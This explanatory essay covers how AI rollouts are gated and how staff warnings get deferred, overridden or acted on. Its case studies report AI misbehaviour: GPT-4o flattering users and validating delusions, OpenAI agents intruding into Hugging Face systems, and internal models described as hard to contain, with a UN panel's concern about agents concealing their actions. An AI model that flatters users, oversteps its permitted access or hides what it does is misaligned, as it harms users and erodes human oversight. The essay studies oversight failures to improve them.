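# How Staff Could Halt an AI Rollout After a Warning Has Been Raised

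## Rollouts, decision points and warnings

An AI rollout is the stepwise release of an AI system to more users, for more uses or with wider permissions. It usually begins inside the company that built the system, then extends to a limited group of outsiders, and reaches the public or paying customers weeks or months later. Employees and testers work closely with the system throughout, and occasionally one of them reports a problem. Whether the report affects the release depends largely on arrangements the organisation made beforehand, especially who has to answer the report and who may stop the release.

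Two kinds of organisation run rollouts. The developer builds the AI model, and the deployer, such as a hospital, bank or ministry, puts it to use. Some companies do both. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses OpenAI's products to distinguish a model from a system: GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access. When something goes wrong, staff can often change the other parts of a system faster than they can replace the model.

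### From internal use to later updates

Companies vary in how many steps they use to roll out a model. Seven of the developers in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) disclose their steps. Google, for example, writes that it may test a model internally, then give it to trusted external testers, then open it to a small portion of its users. Every step contains at least one decision point, when someone must choose whether the rollout continues. A gate is a decision point that the organisation has planned, with required evidence, criteria and named deciders.

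The first step is internal use, which Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization". They expect the most advanced systems to be used internally first, because those systems can automate the work of AI researchers, the scarcest labour such a company has. The decision to begin internal use is easy to miss because it involves no launch date or customer, so staff can treat it as an engineering matter. Anthropic treated it as a real decision in February 2026, when it held its first 24-hour review of a model's alignment (roughly, whether the model behaves as its makers intend) before opening an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to widespread use by staff. The company wanted some assurance that the model would not damage its internal infrastructure. A rollout can also be paused at this stage.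 Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures*, reports that OpenAI paused internal use of a long-running model after monitoring revealed behaviour that the company's earlier tests had missed, and restored limited access in July.

Senior safety staff usually approve internal use, though outsiders may hear of it late. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a designated Responsible Scaling Officer approves relevant deployment decisions. If Anthropic concludes that an internal model poses certain risks well beyond those it has already analysed publicly, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. By then some effects are hard to undo, because code the model wrote has gone into other projects and the model may have helped to train its successor. A model can also harm outsiders before any release. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) recount in *Who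 Can Say No?* how agents in OpenAI's internal training and evaluations compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a separate company, between May and July 2026.

Next, the developer decides which outside testers see which version and how much their findings will count. Anthropic gives external evaluators versions of a model with and without its training against harmful behaviour, and uses their input in its launch decision. Little at this stage is irreversible, since the company can end a tester's access at any time. Time is short, though, because a launch date has often been set by then and the company must weigh any late finding against it. The company can also stop a rollout at this stage, at least for a while. After tests showed that Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, Anthropic released it only to a small number of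 partners for cyber defence. The company noted that its own scaling policy did not require this restriction, so the people in charge chose it. Anthropic split the release of a later model, offering it to vetted partners as Claude Mythos 5 and, with added safeguards, to everyone as Claude Fable 5.

Then a small share of ordinary users gets the new version. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the order of checks for ChatGPT at that time. Staff first ran automated tests, had experts try the model by hand, and carried out safety tests. They then ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users and looking at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. The product team, whose job is to ship the product, typically reads these figures and proposes the next increase. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute,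 a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, objected in Fortune (2025) that relying on gradual rollouts may expose the world to harmful behaviour before developers have fully dealt with it. OpenAI's answer, in effect, is that real use reveals problems that tests miss. Both points seem right. A 5 per cent release limits how many people a fault can reach, but it doesn't protect the people within that 5 per cent. The company can switch them back to the old version but can't undo the effects of advice they have already followed.

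General release is the step that executives most clearly control. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the leadership can approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the result. The company was preparing a new version in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer judge whether the company's periodic risk assessment is adequate and what it means for deployment plans. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps to oversee the company. The board and the trust must explicitly approve the decision only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that the company adds little to a risk that other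 developers already impose.

A rollout is slower to reverse after general release because of its scale. When OpenAI returned ChatGPT to an earlier version of GPT-4o in April 2025, the full rollback took about 24 hours. OpenAI had already reduced the problem the night before by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. After general release, business customers may also have built products on the new version. If the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, it cannot roll back the copies that other people have downloaded.

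Many systems then gain wider permissions. An AI agent can send messages, run code or change records as well as answer questions. Often an administrator or a single employee decides to widen its access, and sometimes nobody makes that decision at all. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite a 2026 survey in which 82 per cent of organisations had found agents running that nobody had approved. A vendor of control tools commissioned the survey, and Rosenbacke and colleagues advise treating the figure as rough. They recommend giving every agent a named owner, a one-line purpose, no more permissions than the purpose needs, and an expiry date. Revoking a permission is quick, but it may be impossible to recover a payment the agent has already sent.

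Finally there are updates, which in practice never end. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT within about a year, each combining many small adjustments that staff had tested separately. Someone must decide whether each update needs a fresh review, and that decision often falls to the team that made the change. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, the company reassesses a model covered by EU law if it has reason to think that its earlier grounds for accepting the risk no longer hold. This could happen because further training has materially changed what the model can do, or because new integrations have materially increased the risk. Someone still has to judge which changes are material. Each update also makes the last well-tested version older, so returning to it becomes less attractive.

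### A hospital and a purchased tool

A deployer goes through similar steps with less information. Suppose a hospital buys a tool that reads medical notes and flags patients who may be getting worse. The medical director and the IT department first run it silently to compare its flags with what happened to the patients. One ward then uses it in patient care. The ward's senior nurse and doctor say whether it helps, and a committee approves each further ward. Some months later the hospital widens the tool's permissions by letting it page the night doctor directly. The vendor also updates the tool, perhaps without anyone at the hospital approving the change.

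Staff habits probably do more than the contract to make a rollout hard to undo. Once nurses have stopped doing their own scoring rounds, switching the tool off leaves a gap that did not exist before it arrived. The knowledge needed for a good decision is also split between the hospital and the developer. Hospital staff cannot retrain the model, and the developer may know little about how they use it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that IBM and Writer, which sell to businesses, disclose that they lack key information from deployers about how much people use their models and for what. A nurse who notices that the tool misses a certain kind of patient may have evidence that nobody at the vendor has. Rosenbacke and colleagues expect harm from frontier systems, if it comes, to occur first in organisations like this one.

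### A tester's message at 5 per cent

An invented example illustrates the terms. A developer has given a new version of its assistant to 5 per cent of users. At 2 p.m. on a Tuesday, a tester with clinical training writes to the launch team to report that, in long conversations, the assistant encourages people to stop taking prescribed medicines or put off seeing a doctor. She attaches nine transcripts. Usage figures show that people with the new version come back more often and rate its answers higher. The developer plans to expand the rollout to 25 per cent of users at 9 a.m. the next day.

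A warning is a statement by someone with relevant knowledge that continuing may cause harm, or that the evidence for safety is flawed. Her message warns of both, because high ratings do not measure whether medical advice is sound. A warning does not have to be proof, so her message counts as one even though nine transcripts cannot show how common the behaviour is.

Deferral means letting a rollout continue without answering a warning that someone has received. For example, the product manager might thank the tester, open a ticket and put the warning on next week's agenda, but the rollout still goes to 25 per cent at nine. Deferral doesn't require bad faith, and it can feel like diligence to the person doing it. Asking the tester for fifty more transcripts is sensible, but it is still deferral if the rollout expands in the meantime.

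Or the head of product might read the transcripts that afternoon and have two colleagues run the same conversations on the old version. They find that it gives the same advice about as often, so she writes that the expansion will go ahead, gives that reason and signs her name. This is an override, a recorded decision to continue despite a warning, with reasons and a named decider. It may be a bad decision, because the advice could be dangerous in both versions. But the tester can now see her reasoning and challenge it, and if someone is harmed, it will be clear who decided and why.

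The third possibility is that someone cancels the nine o'clock step and keeps the release at 5 per cent while doctors and engineers examine the behaviour. This is a hold, a temporary halt while a warning is examined. During a hold, the 5 per cent can still talk to the assistant about their medicines. To protect them, the company needs a rollback, which returns users to an earlier version or a narrower release. Withdrawal goes further by taking the system out of use. Holds, rollbacks and withdrawals are all types of halt, which is any act that stops a rollout from going further.

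Halting a rollout requires someone with stop authority, the recognised power to order a halt without first getting someone else's agreement. The engineer on duty has this authority if she can freeze the release and explain her decision afterwards. If she first needs a vice-president's agreement, the vice-president has the authority, and nobody can use it while the vice-president is on a plane and can't be reached.

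### Four pairs that are easy to confuse

A veto, unlike advice, holds even when the other side disagrees. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group gives advice, since the leadership may reject its recommendations. The tester's message is also advice, however good her evidence. If she had a veto, her "no" would keep the release at 5 per cent even if the head of product thought her wrong. Rosenbacke and colleagues want every AI company to answer who can stop a system, as opposed to recommending a stop or asking for a delay.

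People also confuse a hold with a cancellation. A hold might delay the assistant by two days, and it ends with a decision to resume, change or drop the release. A cancellation ends the release permanently. A manager who mistakes a hold for a cancellation will ask for enough proof to justify cancelling a product, which nine transcripts can't provide.

Raising a concern internally means taking it to a manager, the launch team or a reporting channel inside the organisation. Whistleblowing usually means reporting suspected wrongdoing to someone outside, such as a regulator or a journalist, although some laws also protect internal reports. Anthropic has separate commitments for the two. Staff can report possible breaches of its scaling policy to more than one recipient, anonymously if they wish, and the company undertakes not to use non-disparagement agreements to keep employees from raising safety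 concerns in public. Neither commitment would help the tester much that Tuesday, because bad medical advice may not breach a policy on catastrophic risk, and going public would take longer than she has.

The last pair is the off-switch and the authority to use it. Rosenbacke and colleagues call these technical control and institutional control, and argue that the first gives little protection without the second. A dozen engineers at the invented company could probably cut the rollout from 5 per cent of users to zero from their laptops, but perhaps none of them believes they are allowed to. Conversely, an executive with the authority to order a rollback may find that nobody kept the old version ready to run.

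At two o'clock on Tuesday afternoon, the company has a warning from someone qualified to give it, a working switch, and nineteen hours to act before nine on Wednesday. Whether her warning can halt the rollout depends on what else the company already has in place.

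## How warnings come to be deferred

Suppose a tester sends a message on Tuesday afternoon warning that the assistant encourages people to stop taking their medicines. Nobody replies, and at nine on Wednesday the release grows from 5 to 25 per cent of users as planned. The company has deferred her warning only if, before nine, the message had reached someone who could hold the release, or whose job was to pass it to such a person, and nobody with the power to decide had answered her claim.

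An answer has to address the substance of the warning. The head of product might reply that the tester is mistaken, that she is right but the harm is tolerable, or that engineers have already fixed the fault. A thank-you, a ticket number or a sincere promise to look into it is not an answer. The answer also has to arrive in time, since a careful reply on Thursday comes after another fifth of users have received the new version. Deferral therefore begins at the first decision point that passes without an answer. After general release there may be no more decision points, and unless someone has set a deadline for a reply, a warning can then go unanswered for months without anyone noticing.

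The release could also grow on Wednesday for other reasons, which call for different repairs. If the tester had never tried those conversations, the company would not know about the problem, and better tests or monitoring would help correct that ignorance. If her manager told her not to send the message, or removed the transcripts before passing it on, he suppressed the warning. She would then need a way around him and protection from retaliation. If the head of product answered the warning and rejected it, that was an override, and anyone unhappy with the result would need to look at who makes such decisions and on what evidence. When a company defers a warning, it has the information but nobody has decided anything about it. More testing or a confidential hotline would not have helped on Tuesday, because the tester needed someone who was obliged to answer her before nine o'clock.

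Real cases often mix suppression and deferral. A manager who softens a warning while summarising it suppresses part of it, and executives who read only the softer version may then defer it in good faith.

### Forms of deferral

The recipient may judge the warning too vague. People who spend hours with a model can sense that something has changed before they can say what. The product team asks for a rate, a category of harm or a conversation it can reproduce, and treats the warning as unfinished until it gets one. Each request is reasonable, but it leaves the investigation to the person with the least time and the fewest tools for it, while the launch date doesn't change. The engineers who doubted the space shuttle Challenger's seals in 1986 faced a similar demand.

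Decision-makers may defer a warning because the metrics are good, even when those metrics measure something other than the problem it describes. A user of the invented assistant who is glad to hear that he can stop taking his tablets will give that answer a thumbs-up. High ratings would be expected whether the tester was right or wrong, so they aren't evidence against her warning.

A manager may send the warning for more study and let the rollout continue in the meantime. The study may be sincere, and continuing is sometimes defensible. If the complaint is about a clumsy tone, for example, users lose little while the company learns from wider use. That argument fails when the harm is serious or permanent. The results may also arrive too late to change the decision, because by then the team has announced the launch and people tend to stick with a plan they have already invested in.

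Finally, a warning may reach many people without anyone being responsible for acting on it. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of who may interrupt a running system, gives an example from outside AI. Early one morning in February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator in a Massachusetts transit station, and his shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. For more than twenty minutes, riders walked past a marked, working stop button that any of them was allowed to press. A transit employee eventually stopped the escalator, and McCluskey died ten days later. A warning posted to an internal channel with thousands of readers can go unheeded in much the same way.

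### GPT-4o, April 2025

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o is the best-documented case of good test results outweighing a vague warning about an AI model, because the company published its own account a week after the launch. Each change in the update had looked beneficial on its own. Expert testers then tried the combined model by hand, and some reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, the habit of flattering and agreeing with users, in this testing, although staff had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for some time. The automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it.

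OpenAI then considered whether to withhold the update based only on the testers' impressions. It decided to launch, citing the positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call". Its account doesn't name who made the decision.

The rollout began on Thursday, 24 April and finished on Friday. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode. Staff watched early usage for two days, and by Sunday they could see that the model was validating users' doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. They began the rollback on Monday. The company acted within days of getting evidence from real use, although it already had the testers' evidence before the rollout began.

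Press accounts describe the warning more specifically. A New York Times investigation, republished as Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, identifies the update as a candidate that staff called HH. Four employees told the newspaper that users preferred HH's responses and were more likely to return to it daily. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said HH felt off. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, which summarises the same investigation, goes further, reporting that the team found HH too sycophantic and warned against the release, and that management approved it to prioritise engagement.

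The Decoder's report that a team called the model "sycophantic" conflicts with OpenAI's statement that sycophancy was not an explicit concern in testing. OpenAI's published guide to model behaviour, the Model Spec, already discouraged sycophancy, so a team that used the word would have been reporting a specific breach of a written standard. OpenAI had direct access to the testers' reports, but also an interest in presenting them as ambiguous. The Decoder's account is second-hand, and people may have applied the label afterwards. The accounts agree that specialists objected before launch and that OpenAI gave more weight to favourable user tests.

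Those user tests were also weaker evidence than they looked. The update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI suspects helped make the model more agreeable. The A/B test then used the same kind of ratings, among other measures, to judge the result, so to some extent the company trained the model to win approval and then treated that approval as a sign of quality. No test in the launch process measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, while staff used tests of problems such as deception more to track progress. What the testers had noticed therefore fell outside every category that could stop the release.

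This case is close to an override, because the company weighed the warning and had a reason for going ahead. But its reason, that users liked the model, did not address the testers' concern, and nobody had established what the testers were noticing. If there were a signed internal record, the decision would count as an override, though a badly reasoned one.

OpenAI then changed its launch process. It promised to approve model behaviour explicitly for each launch and to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible grounds for blocking one. It committed to blocking launches on qualitative signals even when A/B tests look good, and it added tests for sycophancy. Some launches would get an "alpha" phase, in which volunteers try the model and give direct feedback. These changes address the right failure, but OpenAI did not say who would give the approval or how much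 unease among testers would be enough to withhold it, so a future product team could still decide that the testers' doubts were too weak to block a launch.

### Bard, 2023

Google's launch of its chatbot Bard is harder to classify because accounts differ on what happened to the warning as it moved up through management. In December 2022, a month after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google's leadership declared a competitive "code red". Employees told Bloomberg that leaders thought the public might forgive the faults of new products if the company called them "experiments", according to a report archived by the AI Incident Database. That month Jen Gennai, Google's AI governance lead, met the group that reviewed products against the company's AI principles. According to HR Reporter's *Google workers question ethics of Bard chatbot*, Gennai told them they might have to compromise to speed up the launch,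 including by releasing Bard before every part had met certain quality thresholds.

In February 2023 a Google employee posted an internal message calling Bard "worse than useless" and asking the company not to launch it. Almost 7,000 people saw it and many agreed, according to Windows Central's *Google reportedly ignored warnings before launching the 'worse than useless' Bard*. Staff had reported that Bard gave potentially fatal advice on scuba diving and landing a plane. The message was blunt and its request was specific, but a post to thousands of colleagues doesn't oblige any one of them to reply.

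A formal warning followed in March, when two reviewers working under Gennai wrote a risk evaluation recommending that Google block the release. Business Insider India, citing the New York Times, reports an allegation that Gennai removed that recommendation from the document and played down the risks. Gennai replied that she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and sent the longer analysis to a committee of senior managers from the product, research and business sides. The committee judged a limited experimental launch appropriate. InsideHook's *Google Employees Called AI Chatbot Bard a “Pathological Liar”* relays Bloomberg's report that Gennai overruled the evaluation. She responded that senior leaders from other groups had also taken part in the decision. Google opened Bard to the public in preview in March.

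If Gennai removed the recommendation before the committee saw it, she suppressed the warning, and the committee can't be blamed for leaving it unanswered. If the committee knew that the reviewers wanted to block Bard and approved it anyway with reasons, it overrode the warning. Both accounts fit her statement that she added risks, since the committee could have received a longer list of risks without the sentence advising against release. Deciding between them would require the text that reached the committee. Apart from Gennai's replies and Google's statements, the evidence comes from two newspapers and largely from unnamed employees, so the rewriting remains an allegation, which Gennai disputes.

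Calling the release an "experiment" also helped to defer the warnings. A limited release can be a sensible response to uncertainty if the organisation has decided which results would end it. If it hasn't, the label lets a company treat the launch itself as the further study that its reviewers' objections seemed to require.

### Uber, 2018

In 2018 an Uber test car hit and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, and the company then suspended its autonomous-vehicle testing, as Perez notes. The suspension shows that Uber was able to stop its cars. The Information, a technology news site, reported later that year that a manager in Uber's test operations had emailed executives about safety problems only days before the crash. If the report is right, Uber kept its cars on the road after a warning. That alone doesn't show that Uber deferred the warning, because a few days is a short time to investigate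 a fleet. Whether it did depends on whether any of those executives answered the email, limited the driving or set a date for deciding.

### From May to July 2026 at OpenAI

Staff may also see signs of a problem without anyone raising a warning. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* examines such a delay in the incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts established by the UN General Assembly, published the brief in September 2026. According to a summary by Rosenbacke and colleagues, OpenAI's engineers saw some unauthorised traffic in May but understood its wider significance only during an audit in July. Hugging Face's own defences detected and stopped the intrusion into its systems. OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own agents four days later, according to Perez. Axios reports in *Labs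 are begging for someone to slow the AI race* that the incident then prompted OpenAI to pause parts of its frontier-model development.

Unauthorised traffic becomes a warning only when someone says that continuing may cause harm. If an engineer told a superior in May that the tests were no longer secure, and the tests went on without a reply, then OpenAI deferred a warning. If engineers treated the traffic as a routine fault, the company didn't know of the danger, even though its staff had seen part of it. The summary of the brief fits the second reading better. Either way, apparently nobody in May was responsible for asking what the traffic implied for the rest of the testing programme, and an audit addressed that question only two months later.

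*The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026) argues that the panel's brief treats the incident mainly as a failure of model alignment when it was a failure of corporate oversight. In its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel did write that the immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices, but it considered the prospect of agents adopting their own goals and concealing their actions graver. Tucker and colleagues' emphasis seems more useful for explaining the delay. Misaligned goals may explain what the agents did, but they don't explain why people who had seen unauthorised traffic took until July to grasp what it meant. The panel's concern still bears on future cases, because staff will have fewer signs to notice if agents become better at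 hiding what they do.

### Widespread doubt without a named decision

*AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report published in November, describes a borderline case under the definition. It draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. According to these sources, many employees no longer believe their companies' most powerful unreleased models can be released safely. The models have been difficult to contain or control in internal tests. Some employees fear executives will put profit ahead of safety, and several said executives no longer understood how severe the risks are.

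Such statements are warnings in substance, but it is unclear which decision they are meant to stop. Some of the insiders think researchers can solve the control problem, while others want companies to stop training new models altogether. The staff are also debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. An executive who wanted to answer all of them would face several incompatible proposals. Neither company had released the models in question, so both were arguably heeding the warning as far as public release was concerned, but internal use is itself a step in a rollout. An Anthropic spokesperson made nearly the same point to Mills, saying that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe".

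Some of the people giving the warning had the authority to slow their own companies, so the usual explanation, that bad news never reached the top, doesn't fit well either. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote publicly that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent and said that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He was supporting Jacob Coxon, a colleague who had just resigned over the race between the two companies. Perez notes that more than 1,200 employees of frontier companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed a statement in July calling for an international capacity to pace AI development.

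Several of these leaders believe that slowing down alone would achieve little because rivals would continue. That is a real argument, and a company would be overriding its staff's doubts if it applied the argument to a particular model, in writing and over a named person's signature. But when the argument remains a general remark about the industry, each launch can go ahead without anyone having to justify it. OpenAI did tell Mills that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic pointed to delays in the initial training of a recent model to allow for more security.

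This evidence is therefore too weak to call the whole situation deferral. The sources were unnamed, and the views of two dozen people don't show how many of their colleagues agree. A narrower claim would be easier to assess. If an employee asks the company not to give a particular model access to its code until the model passes a particular containment test, someone can say yes or no by a set date, and everyone can see if the date passes without an answer.

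### Perez's incident data

Individual cases can't show how often organisations fail to stop a harmful system. Perez tried to measure this using the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit's public catalogue of reported AI harms and near harms. The May 2026 version contained 1,480 incidents. Perez used 80 to develop the coding scheme and had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, code the other 1,400 independently. Each model used the database's summary and up to eight reports per incident to judge whether AI was central to the harm, what stopped the system if anything did, and whether a stop would have been feasible. Perez excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental, leaving 1,213.

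In 972 of these, about 80 per cent, nothing stopped the system. Among those 972 incidents:

- In 340, a stop was available and nobody used it.
- In 632, a stop was possible but absent. For 506 of them the missing element was legal or institutional authority to carry out or compel a stop, and for 126 it was technology that someone would have had to build.

Perez did not code any incident as impossible to stop in principle. Of the 241 stops, only 32 came from automatic cut-offs inside the system, and the rest came from company decisions, infrastructure providers, agencies and courts.

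The 340 incidents come closest to deferral, since someone could have acted and did not. But they rest on the judgment of feasibility, the least certain of the three. The two models agreed on whether AI was central in 91 per cent of incidents (Cohen's kappa 0.47), on what stopped the system in 80 per cent (0.46), and on feasibility in 60 per cent (0.32). Kappa corrects for chance agreement, and a score of 1 means perfect agreement. It tends to be low when most cases fall into one category, as they do here, but 0.32 is still weak. Perez also re-examined 24 incidents on which the models had agreed, chosen mainly because they were hard or important, and changed the judgments on five.

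Much of the disagreement concerned companies that could have switched off their own systems but had no legal duty to do so. One model might code that stop as available and the other as absent because nobody could compel it. The models split in this way on 273 of the 972 incidents. Where no other rule settled the coding, Perez counted the stop as available, which worked against the study's thesis that legal authority is the main gap. The figure of 340 may therefore be too high. The overall finding that most systems kept running is much better supported. Of the 677 incidents that both models coded identically without any later adjustment, 82.6 per cent had no stop.

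A separate rule affects the 506 cases of missing authority. When the harm came from AI-generated content that people spread through platforms, such as deepfakes, the coding scheme automatically classed the gap as legal. Perez reasoned that these cases mainly lacked a duty to remove the content and a remedy that works across borders. According to the scheme, reliable screening of such content in advance also isn't technically feasible, so another researcher could reasonably class many of these cases as technical. Perez found that reclassifying as technical all 78 cases in which the rule had settled a disagreement would lower the legal share from 80 per cent to 68 per cent. But both models had cited the rule in 249 of the 506 cases. If all 249 became technical, only about 41 per cent of the gaps would be legal and the headline finding would reverse.

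The split also varies widely with the kind of harm and system, as this breakdown of the 632 incidents shows:

| Harm or system | Authority missing | Technology missing |
|---|---|---|
| Economic harm | 128 | 11 |
| Societal harm | 129 | 14 |
| Informational harm | 236 | 50 |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 |
| Systems that are not agents | 467 | 71 |
| Systems that assist a human decision | 34 | 25 |
| Autonomous agents | 5 | 30 |

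Perez did not plan this comparison in advance, and the coders judged autonomy and type of harm less reliably than what had stopped a system. Still, the contrast is large. A company releasing an agent shouldn't assume that it only has to decide who may switch the agent off, because there may be no way to do so. The 51 physical cases include 18 chatbots and similar systems, mostly involving self-harm or medical advice, which is the kind of harm the invented tester reported.

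These figures don't show how often staff had warned anyone, because Perez's codes cover what stopped a system and what could have, but not whether an employee had objected. The public reports behind the codes would seldom include this anyway, since internal warnings usually surface only through a leak, a lawsuit or a company's own postmortem. Missing authority in Perez's sense is also mostly a matter of law, so the 506 cases don't represent 506 employees who lacked permission to halt a release.

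A case can be coded as a stop even if a warning was deferred. Perez counts Uber's suspension of testing as a stop, although it came after the pedestrian's death. A shopping mall that docked its security robots within days of one hitting a child is coded as no stop, because the harm was already complete. The distinction makes some sense if Uber's testing programme was a continuing danger, but neither code records what staff had said beforehand. When a warning works, the system may never harm anyone, so the incident is less likely to enter the database.

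Researchers would need a record of every warning, including those that led to a hold and those that proved mistaken, to measure how often organisations defer them. Only the organisations could keep such a record. Rosenbacke and colleagues want them to publish counts from these records, and consider the number of decisions that changed after a challenge the most informative.

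## Gates where a rollout can be stopped

The invented company's process didn't require anyone to deal with the tester's warning before the release expanded at nine on Wednesday. If there had been a gate at that point, named people would have had to read her message first and decide whether the release could expand. They might still have decided badly, but the release could not have expanded just because nobody had replied.

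Manufacturers have used gates for decades, so there is some evidence about when they work and how they fail.

### Cooper's stages and gates

Robert Cooper, a Canadian researcher on product development, set out the standard method in *Stage-Gate Systems* (1990). He divided the work on a new product into five stages: a quick assessment, a detailed investigation, development, testing, and full production and launch. Each stage has a gate before it, where the company decides whether to spend more. Each stage usually costs more than the one before, so the company can learn something before it spends the larger sums.

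The project team brings a set of required deliverables to each gate, such as test results or a market study. The gatekeepers are senior managers with the authority to commit people and money to the next stage. They judge the project against two kinds of criteria. Must-meet criteria are yes-or-no questions, and one "no" is enough to stop the project. Should-meet criteria are desirable qualities that the gatekeepers score and add up, so a strength in one can make up for a weakness in another. The gatekeepers then choose one of four outcomes:

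- Go: the project enters the next stage with the resources it needs.
- Kill: the project ends.
- Hold: the project waits, often because other projects have a better claim on the same people or money.
- Recycle: the team redoes part of the last stage and comes back.

If the gatekeepers kept the assistant at 5 per cent while doctors examined the tester's transcripts, Cooper would probably call that a "recycle", though it would also be a "hold" in the wider sense of a temporary halt.

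Whether a staff warning can stop a rollout depends largely on which kind of criterion the company uses. Suppose it scores user ratings, speed, cost and safety out of ten and expands the release if the total passes 28. An assistant that scores 9 for user ratings, 9 for speed, 8 for cost and 3 for safety gets 29 and goes ahead. If answering every serious warning is a must-meet criterion instead, high scores elsewhere can't make up for an unanswered warning. OpenAI promised roughly this change after the GPT-4o update, when it said it would let problems with model behaviour block a launch.

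Cooper designed his gates to stop products that would lose money, which is why his gatekeepers control budgets. They have a reason to cancel a weak project, since they can spend the money on a better one. That reason mostly disappears when a release is popular and the harm falls on its users, so a company can't assume that good commercial gatekeepers will also be good safety gatekeepers.

### Gates that never stop anything

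Many companies have gates at which nobody stops a project. In *The Stage-Gate Idea-to-Launch Process* (2008), Cooper cited benchmarking research in which only about a third of firms had tough gates throughout the process. He described a maker of communications equipment that put a project's expected sales into the company's financial plan as soon as the project passed the first gate. Managers could not kill the project without missing their own targets, so the later gates became rubber stamps. Cooper also described hollow gates, where managers approve a project but don't assign the people or money it needs.

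An AI company creates the same problem when it announces a launch date before its reviewers have finished. Its safety gate can also be ineffective. For example, it might approve a release on condition that someone monitors long conversations about medicines, but give no one the time to do it.

Gatekeepers also grow attached to their own earlier decisions. Boulding, Morgan and Staelin tested this experimentally in *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain* (1997). They asked managers to decide about a product launch, then gave them strong evidence that the product was failing. Many managers stayed committed to it. Giving the decision to someone who had not made the original choice was one of the few remedies that helped. The decisions were simulated, and having their careers at stake would probably make people more reluctant to reverse themselves. The person who approved the 5 per cent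 release should therefore not be the only judge of whether to expand it to 25 per cent.

Critics of the method have the opposite worry, that strict gates make teams rigid. Sethi and Iqbal (2008), in *Stage-Gate Controls, Learning Failure, and Adverse Effect on Novel New Products*, surveyed product development projects and found that those with strict gate criteria tended to be less flexible. Inflexible teams learned less, and their novel products did worse in the market. A survey can't fully separate the effect of strict gates from other traits of the companies that choose them. But the effect is plausible, because a team that has promised to meet fixed criteria at the next gate has little reason to report a discovery that would change the plan.

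Cooper accepted much of this. In *What's Next? After Stage-Gate* (2014) he reviewed complaints that the process was too linear, too rigid and full of paperwork, and described companies that had adapted it. Within each stage, their teams repeatedly build something, show it to users and revise it, and they use fewer gates for less risky projects. He had also urged companies to cut what gatekeepers must read, citing a Johnson & Johnson division that replaced long presentations with one page and a few supporting slides.

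The objection about learning applies strongly to AI, because some faults only appear in real use. This is a good argument for small releases, but a weaker one for expanding a release while a warning about it is open, since the company can keep learning from the 5 per cent. Rigid criteria would also be bad for staff who raise warnings, because the criteria may not cover the problem they notice. In 2024 Anthropic stopped relying on evaluations specified in advance, partly because they might miss emerging risks, and began to require an affirmative case that a model was far enough from a dangerous level of capability. This lets reviewers consider unexpected problems, but it also gives executives more room to argue.

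Paperwork is also a burden. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes long commentaries on AI companies' safety documents, welcomed the candour of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report but remarked in *Anthropic Risk Report* on having another 186 pages to read every so often. Outsiders can use a document of that length to check a company's reasoning, but a gatekeeper on a deadline needs the open warnings on the first page.

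### Who decides at three AI developers

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published frameworks for handling the most severe risks from their models. Under all three, executives or bodies inside the company ordinarily decide whether a rollout goes ahead.

| Developer | Who advises | Who decides | Who else can block or reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Internal experts and staff; usually some outside experts | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, when the case leans heavily on risks that other developers already pose |
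| OpenAI | The Safety Advisory Group | The chief executive or someone the chief executive designates | The board, which may reverse a decision |
| Google DeepMind | Staff who prepare the safety case | A corporate governance body | Nobody else that the framework names |

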